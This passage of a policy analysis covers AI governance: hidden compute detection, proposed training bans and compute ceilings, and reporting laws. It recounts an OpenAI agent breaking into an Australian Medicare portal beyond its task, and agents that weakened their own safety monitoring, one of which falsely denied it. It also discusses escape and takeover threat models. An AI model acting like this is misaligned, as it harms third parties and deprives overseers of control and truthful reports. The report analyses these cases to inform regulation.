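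|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.3 days | Hard to hide, even on purpose |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 23 days | Satellites can usually find it if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 234 days | Looks much like a hospital or a supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 6.4 years | Fits in a 12-meter container |

The number of places to search also rises. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt data center. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a million such businesses, inspectors would visit 10,000 innocent ones.

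The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin because it comes from a single program for classifying satellite images, which found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and such a facility could exceed the EU's threshold within a month.

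As algorithms improve, training a model with the same ability takes less compute. A model that needs $10^{25}$ FLOP today would take 1,000 chips most of a year to train. Once an equally able model needed only a tenth of that compute, the same chips could train it in 23 days, in a building that satellites cannot pick out. An authority can respond by starting early to track new chips from the factory, so that it doesn't have to search for them later. To find chips that are already missing, it would depend more on people who know where they are, but a small site employs few people who could report it.

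## The case for broad limits on AI development, and the replies

Some researchers want governments to stop a whole class of AI development, such as all training above a set amount of compute, without waiting for evidence against any particular model. The most detailed argument for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. Barnett analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. Barnett also helped write the treaty, so the two works aren't independent support for their shared position.

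Their main fear is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and that one with other goals could permanently disempower humanity or wipe it out. Their case for acting before there is proof has four premises:

- Dangerous abilities may exist before tests reveal them.
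- It is much easier to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one.
- Competition wears down narrow rules.
- The means of enforcing a broad limit may soon disappear.

### Dangers that tests find late

Before training a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could by itself set off the development of far more dangerous ones, so governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have long accident records and know how aircraft fail.

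Recent reviews of Anthropic give this premise some support. The company has an early-warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

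Regulators can allow for late tests by setting a threshold well below the dangerous level. Anthropic set its threshold this way, and if its models did cross it unnoticed, the risk was still low. Supporters of a ban can reply that a safety margin works only if someone knows how fast models are improving. A margin meant to last twelve months lasts six if the pace of progress doubles.

This premise supports wide margins and frequent tests more clearly than it supports a ban. It would justify a ban only if some dangerous abilities arrived with almost no warning. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic suggests that this can happen with a minor skill, but nobody has shown it for one that could cause a catastrophe.

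### Preventing a model and containing one

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread a model across many chips and save it repeatedly. A company that deleted every copy could not prove this to a rival government. So an authority can enforce a training ban by watching only large clusters, but once a dangerous model exists, the authority has to watch every small cluster that could run it.

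Critics can answer that a model inside its developer's data center is already contained, and that the developer can filter its answers or limit who uses it. They can add that a few chips can run only a few copies of a model, while automating a laboratory's research might take thousands. The point about chips is stronger for AI research than for hacking, because AISI's simulated attacks showed that hacking needs little computing.

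Hacking also creates a problem for MIRI's plan. The plan would let people keep using existing models because, Barnett writes, they "are not catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI has since rated two of its models Critical for hacking. Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous also includes any model that can substantially help develop a more dangerous one, and current models already do some AI research work. If any existing model meets the definition, a training ban that started today would also need controls on inference, which MIRI wants to avoid because they are more invasive.

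### Competition and narrow rules

A company that holds back a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They estimate that a US-only pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-China pause without global enforcement would last a couple of years. Narrow rules also give companies a reason to develop products right up to the limit, as Nvidia did when it designed slower chips to fit each version of the export rules.

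Competition threatens broad limits as well, possibly more, because a cheater gains a longer lead when everyone else has stopped. MIRI proposes mutual inspection to address this. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a slowdown in the US alone would slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, but it would not limit what Chinese developers discover for themselves.

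The premise is convincing against voluntary promises and rules that only one country enforces, but much weaker against a narrow treaty, which would bind competitors too.

### The closing window

Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how hard they are to reverse. Governments could still reverse a refusal to allow inspections, but the spread of chips is difficult to reverse. Better algorithms are almost impossible to take back, and so is a catastrophically dangerous model once someone has built it.

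The treaty would ban clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, that limit would have to drop to a single H100 within two and a half years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

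One objection is that advocates of almost any policy can say it is now or never. Another is that a hasty ban could also be hard to undo. A better objection is that keeping the option of a halt open is less burdensome than using it. Barnett's own recommendations stop short of a halt, so a government could accept the whole premise and only track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require developers to report capabilities, and pursue diplomacy with China.

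Scher and colleagues can reply that algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so the option would weaken anyway. This is true, but it supports restricting research, the part of their plan they like least. They describe research bans as controversial and normally a bad idea, and hope to keep theirs narrow. The treaty would rely on interviews with researchers, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, which they consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Tracking people would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

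### Restricting only demonstrated dangers

Opponents of broad limits argue that governments should restrict only demonstrated dangers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes US policymakers as shifting between the "precautionary principle" and "permissionless innovation". A narrow rule can also specify how large the harm must be. Anthropic's proposed bill applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

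The most obvious drawback of a broad limit is the loss of AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects AI to bring large gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent 5% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A ten-year halt would then result in 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The halt would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.4 points. If AI would prevent 20% of deaths, the threshold would be 1.5 points.

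This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a halt. It also leaves out the benefits people would still get from existing models and from specialized systems such as self-driving cars, which the treaty allows.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, given how strictly governments regulate nuclear plants. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI better than humans at every task. But the case for a halt also depends on how much of the risk it would remove, which may be little if some developers evade it or if it only delays the same danger. Amodei also argues that the probability of disaster isn't fixed, because developers can change it by training models carefully and holding them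 back when something looks wrong. Scher and colleagues doubt that care would be enough, since nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

Opponents also fear that the treaty would concentrate power. It would gather the world's AI chips into monitored sites, track researchers, and give the US and China the first seats on its governing council. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This comparison favors the treaty less than it seems to, because they also think an aligned superintelligence is unlikely any time soon, whereas the monitoring powers would exist from the first day.

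People may also ignore a rule they think excessive. In 1974 the US adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, mainly to save fuel. Drivers widely disregarded it, and Congress repealed it in 1995. A compute ceiling would apply to far fewer people, and inspectors could monitor the chips, so it would depend less on voluntary compliance. A research ban is more like the speed limit, because tens of thousands of people could do the banned research on a laptop.

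Finally, a ban may be hard to end. The treaty proposal suggests lifting it once alignment research has a track record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and safeguards against misuse are strong. But researchers might struggle to build that track record without the advanced systems that the treaty forbids. An expiry date would ensure that the ban ended, but developers could then make a very large jump in capabilities on the day it expired. If algorithms improved threefold a year despite the ban, developers would get 243 times as much from each FLOP after five years.

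Much of the disagreement is about what counts as demonstrating a danger. If only an actual disaster counts, a narrow rule comes too late for any harm that society cannot recover from. If a good test counts, supporters of narrow rules can act before the disaster, and the remaining dispute is about who has to prove what when test results are unclear.

### Four compute ceilings

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in several proposals for international agreements. Four of the proposals set a ceiling above which training would be illegal: the MIRI treaty, *Toward a Global Regime*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

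| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Ban on computing faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP | – |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | $10^{25}$ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{19}$ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP per second |

Proposed ceilings on training compute range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. The lowest would forbid training another model as large as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a ceiling that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They would also limit further training of models that predate their proposed treaty to $10^{23}$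 FLOP. A ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP is ten times the threshold in the American state laws, so it would mainly restrict future models.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the same ceiling of $10^{27}$ operations, but their speed limits differ. A cluster running at the top speed allowed would take more than three years to reach the ceiling under *A Narrow Path*, compared with 116 days under *Keep the Future Human*. Few companies would spend three years training one model, so in practice the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* restricts training more than the ceiling does.

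A low compute ceiling has a wider safety margin but is easier to break in secret. A hundred H100s, which fit in a shipping container, would take about eight months at half speed to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, but about 640 years to reach $10^{27}$. The strictest treaty therefore depends most on finding small hidden sites, which is the hardest part of enforcement.

*Toward a Global Regime* proposes using a broad set of capability tests to adjust the compute ceiling. Regulators would lower the ceiling when a model matched earlier models' performance with less compute. They would not need to identify each dangerous ability, but flawed tests would still put the ceiling in the wrong place.

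### Bans on superintelligence and pauses triggered by a capability

A government could instead ban superintelligence itself, as *A Narrow Path* proposes to do for twenty years. Such a ban is hard to define, however. The MIRI treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that standard, and a court could hardly apply it in advance. The treaty therefore adds that anyone who develops AI without authorization and in breach of its limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. Although the ban expresses the treaty's purpose, inspectors would in practice enforce the ceilings and research rules.

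A capability-triggered pause allows development until a model shows a specified ability, such as copying itself to new computers and surviving there without human help. This blocks the fewest harmless projects. But the pause takes effect only after developers have trained the model, when containing it is harder. Choosing an ability that emerges earlier addresses this problem. MIRI wants to stop before models can automate AI research, but METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's July models shows how hard that point may be to recognize.

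Barnett and colleagues describe a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, in which governments act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. Governments would begin with an emergency shutdown, and might then have to monitor how people use existing models and even consumer computers. If a narrow rule fails, governments could therefore end up imposing a broader ban than the one the rule's supporters rejected.

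The same paper proposes a worldwide halt to AI chip production, which avoids having to define a dangerous model. Rival governments could verify factory closures from satellite images and electricity use. According to the paper, a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough. The halt would not affect the 20 million frontier chips that already exist, and it would also stop production for harmless uses.

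### Limits on the speed of progress

Most of these designs set a fixed limit, whereas a growth limit would let AI continue to improve, but more slowly. Lifland and colleagues report that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

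The SAFE AI Act would give an American agency some of these tools. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, which Jacobs' office presents as a federal minimum that states may exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a later discussion draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which they think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Because CAISI could set limits for each company without a new law, the draft would create a broad power that might be used narrowly.

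The best evidence on how fast models are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

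The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

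The finding strengthens the case for a growth limit but also shows that one would be hard to enforce. If CAISI had capped growth at 1.5 times the old pace, Anthropic would be over the cap according to the central estimate and under it according to the estimate with other companies' models. A company facing a fine would contest the choice of benchmarks. Limits on inputs, such as the compute a company may use for research, are easier to enforce because inspectors can measure the inputs.

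If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, a ban on AI assistance would reduce the pace to about 1.2 times the old one. Progress would continue because people and compute would still produce it. Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, and at twice the old pace, that period would bring as much progress as three years did before.

### Defining recursive self-improvement

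Some proposals would ban or pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same job better. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone has defined the term clearly enough to enforce such a rule, and asks whether it covers a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but supporters of a ban would have to answer the same questions.

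The table applies three possible definitions to three cases:

| Definition | An agent fixes a bug in training code | Agents run experiments and a person chooses among the results | Agents design and start a training run unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI in AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI that improves the process of making further improvements | Arguable | Arguable | Covered |
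| AI research without meaningful human oversight | Not covered if an engineer checks the fix | Depends how closely the person looks | Covered |

The first definition is clear, but it would ban ordinary programming tools. The second comes closest to the worry, but it would cover almost any improvement to research software, since almost any such improvement makes the next a little easier. The third is the most practical if the law defines oversight. An engineer who approves 480 changes in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, and might be present without overseeing anything. All three definitions cover unattended training runs, so a narrow ban on those looks enforceable, though a general ban on self-improvement doesn't.

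A law can also slow the process without defining it. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, would do this in two ways, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would cap the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research and development. It would also require a waiting period after the last change to a new model's weights, during which the developer could sell or test the model but not use it to automate research. The limits would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

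Inspectors could check compliance with both rules from computing records. However, a percentage cap would not stop research from growing, because a company that doubled its total compute could also double its research compute. The waiting period may be more effective. If a company produces a new model every four months and must wait three months before using it for research, each cycle takes seven months. Lorica objects to similar proposals on the grounds that public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools. That is a good objection if the delay is meant as a safety test, but it matters less if the delay is meant to gain time.

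In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses California's SB 27, which might impose absolute limits on capabilities. He would not have endorsed it a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented badly or too aggressively. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US has tried a broad pause on risky research before. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, sometimes to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

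The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So many exemptions suggest either that the rule was too broad at first or that they were too easy to get. In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause. This shows that a government can end a broad pause, though this one was relatively easy to end because it covered only federal funding.

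The definition caused trouble here too. In 2016 NIH agreed that a project to build hybrid bat coronaviruses fell outside the pause, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, which ran the project, had failed to report a relevant result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. The condition relied on the researchers' own measurements, and a limit on AI capabilities could easily lead to the same kind of dispute.

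### The Chemical Weapons Convention

*Toward a Global Regime* names the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, as one model for controlling AI. The convention combines a broad ban with targeted inspections. It bans all toxic chemicals except those intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, and held in types and amounts that fit those purposes. Inspectors can't check every chemical plant, so three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine much of what companies declare and inspectors visit. The strictest schedule covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, while the loosest covers chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use in large amounts to make plastics. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

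The ban by purpose covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, no list included that family of chemicals, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The treaty's members added Novichok agents to the strictest list the following year. A similar AI treaty could ban the development of systems for mass harm, whatever their size, and send inspectors mainly to large data centers.

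But purpose is a weaker guide for AI. There is no innocent reason for a factory to hold tonnes of a nerve agent, whereas a developer training a very large model usually has a legitimate commercial purpose, and MIRI most fears a danger that nobody intends. The MIRI treaty therefore bans training above its ceiling whatever the purpose, which makes it considerably broader than the convention.

Inspections that follow a list can also miss threats that are not on it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on a hospital in 2017. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists because water companies and factories use it widely. Similarly, a small model trained for cyberattacks would be illegal under an AI treaty but would not be covered by its inspections.

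## Reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers

Regulators cannot target a danger they don't know about. Inspectors can count a company's chips, but the count does not show what its models have done. Developers usually learn of a new ability or failure first, because they run the tests and keep the records. Reporting laws require them to report some of what they know.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and on government bodies to check those disclosures. So far, the checking is less developed than the reliance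 on companies. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Frameworks, test results and incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains three duties. The first requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights and respond to incidents. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also follow it, so voluntary promises become enforceable once published. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework's content, as a California State Assembly analysis points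 out, so a company can easily comply by promising little.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. It must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Companies often use a model themselves before outsiders know it exists, so these summaries may be the state's only early notice.

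Incident reports cover what a model has done. They can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, which makes them especially useful for deciding what to restrict next.

### What counts as an incident

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
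- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and hurt nobody would probably not be reportable.

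The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies these four categories, and New York's definition is similar. The EU's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This definition has no minimum of 50 victims. The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

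The table's details for New York and Illinois come from two guides by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after it has facts to reasonably believe this | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
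| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records law; anonymized yearly summary | Exempt; anonymized yearly summary | Exempt; anonymized yearly summary | Officials must protect confidential information |
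| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's runs from when a company "discovers" a critical safety incident, so a company might spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies and then argue that it discovered the incident only at the end. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois leaves less room for this.

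All frontier developers in California and Illinois must report incidents, but only the large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working through a task on its own, broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. All dates are in Australian time.

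OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian institute, the agent turned to the Medicare statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

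OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company notified Services Australia on September 10 by emailing an inbox for public tips. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny, reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

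The government was also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 35 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and word reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The table gives the deadline under each set of rules, assuming that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, that the model was large enough for the rules to cover it, and that the New York and Illinois laws were already in force. The last column is analysis, not a ruling by any authority.

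| Rules | Deadline | Was the breach reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| California | August 27 | Probably not |
| New York | August 15 | Probably not |
| Illinois | August 15 | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | August 17 | Arguable |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | August 27 | More likely |

The breach doesn't fit any of the state categories. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, there is no sign that anyone died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category doesn't require physical harm, but it covers deceiving the developer, and this agent attacked another party's server.

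The EU's code is a better fit because it mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, or that the rules do not apply to an internal model whose damage occurred in Australia.

The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan federal discussion draft. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of an incident does not require actual harm. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers, and the draft would block states from regulating model development for three years. If Congress passed it unchanged, reports of near misses might increase and reports of deception might stop.

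Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets California share reports with its own legislature and agencies and with the federal government, but it doesn't list foreign governments as recipients or require anyone to tell the victim. A duty to notify the owner of a hacked system would have helped Services Australia more than a shorter deadline for reporting to the state.

A reporting deadline also does nothing to speed up detection. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, as many as 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and 29 afterwards. A 72-hour rule would have shortened the delay by 26 days at most. To shorten it further, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents and review the records promptly.

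### When an agent weakens its own monitoring

The Medicare breach is one of many. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-month, most of them from May or June. A few days later, the company described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

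These two cases come much closer to California's fourth category. An agent that weakens monitoring and lies about it has arguably deceived its developer to get around a control. But under the law, the conduct must also have shown "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI said the behavior might have been benign persistence. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it met this standard, and the developer decides first. If the developer decides that a case does not qualify, the state may never learn about it.

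OpenAI's publication of these cases shows that a company will sometimes disclose more than the law requires. It also makes OpenAI's record look worse than that of a competitor that published nothing, because a count of published incidents reflects a company's openness as well as its safety.

### Why companies report too little

Reporting an incident can bring a company bad publicity, lawsuits and new rules, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The fines for hiding an incident do little to change this. If a company has a 20% chance of being caught, a maximum fine of $1 million costs it $200,000 on average. A large developer could easily lose more than that from the bad publicity of reporting. A cover-up would hurt its reputation further, but only if somebody found out.

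Some reporting delays are more innocent, because engineers want to understand an incident before they describe it and lawyers don't want to have to correct a statement later. State laws deal with this by letting a developer file a short report and then amend it.

The US government has asked for faster reporting without requiring it. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. But the task force did not discuss any new rules at its first official meeting. Companies that want government contracts may heed a warning from senior officials, but they remain free to decide what is worth reporting.

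### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation had a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

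In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends a report to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. They remove anything that identifies the reporter, send back a slip that proves the report was made, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

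People who report also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use these reports as evidence against them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the person has a clean recent record. Airlines must still report accidents separately, so the confidential system supplements the mandatory one.

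State AI laws copy the confidentiality but not the waiver, and they mostly require reports of accidents, not near misses. A voluntary system for reporting near misses could have covered the Medicare breach, while the mandatory rules continued to cover deaths and disasters.

But anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than in the aviation system, which has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers under the law, and only OpenAI was a large one. More companies have probably qualified since, but a reader could still guess which company an anonymized report was about. A waiver is also easier to defend for a tired pilot than for a company that saved money by not monitoring its agents. The waiver could be limited to companies that report quickly,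 fix the fault and warn anyone affected.

### California's first year

The number of incidents reported in California's first year is not yet public. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports, but it gives no count. Cal OES must produce its first summary, with incidents aggregated and anonymized, from January 1, 2027. A very low total would be hard to interpret because the definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that even a bad year could produce none.

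Singer and colleagues give three examples of choices California has to make early: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how to decide which incident reports need attention first.

Incident reports already risk containing too little detail. California's form need only cover four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained more than that, including how the agent got in and what it read. An official who received only the four items might not know which software to fix, or whether other companies' agents could do the same. Requiring every detail at once would delay the first warning, so it would be better to require a short report immediately and a full one later. SB 53 allows developers to amend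 a report but doesn't require them to.

The law begins to address triage by requiring officials to review every developer's report while letting them choose which public reports to review. This priority is sensible because developers have better information, but it is risky because an outsider would use a public report to describe something a developer had left out. In the Australian case, slow triage left a genuine warning from one of the world's best-known AI companies unchecked in a public inbox, and then over a weekend.

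Officials also need enough expertise to recognize an important report. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. The state is therefore competing with the companies it oversees for the same few people.

Someone must be able to act on a report as well as understand it. LawAI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

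### Costs and secrets

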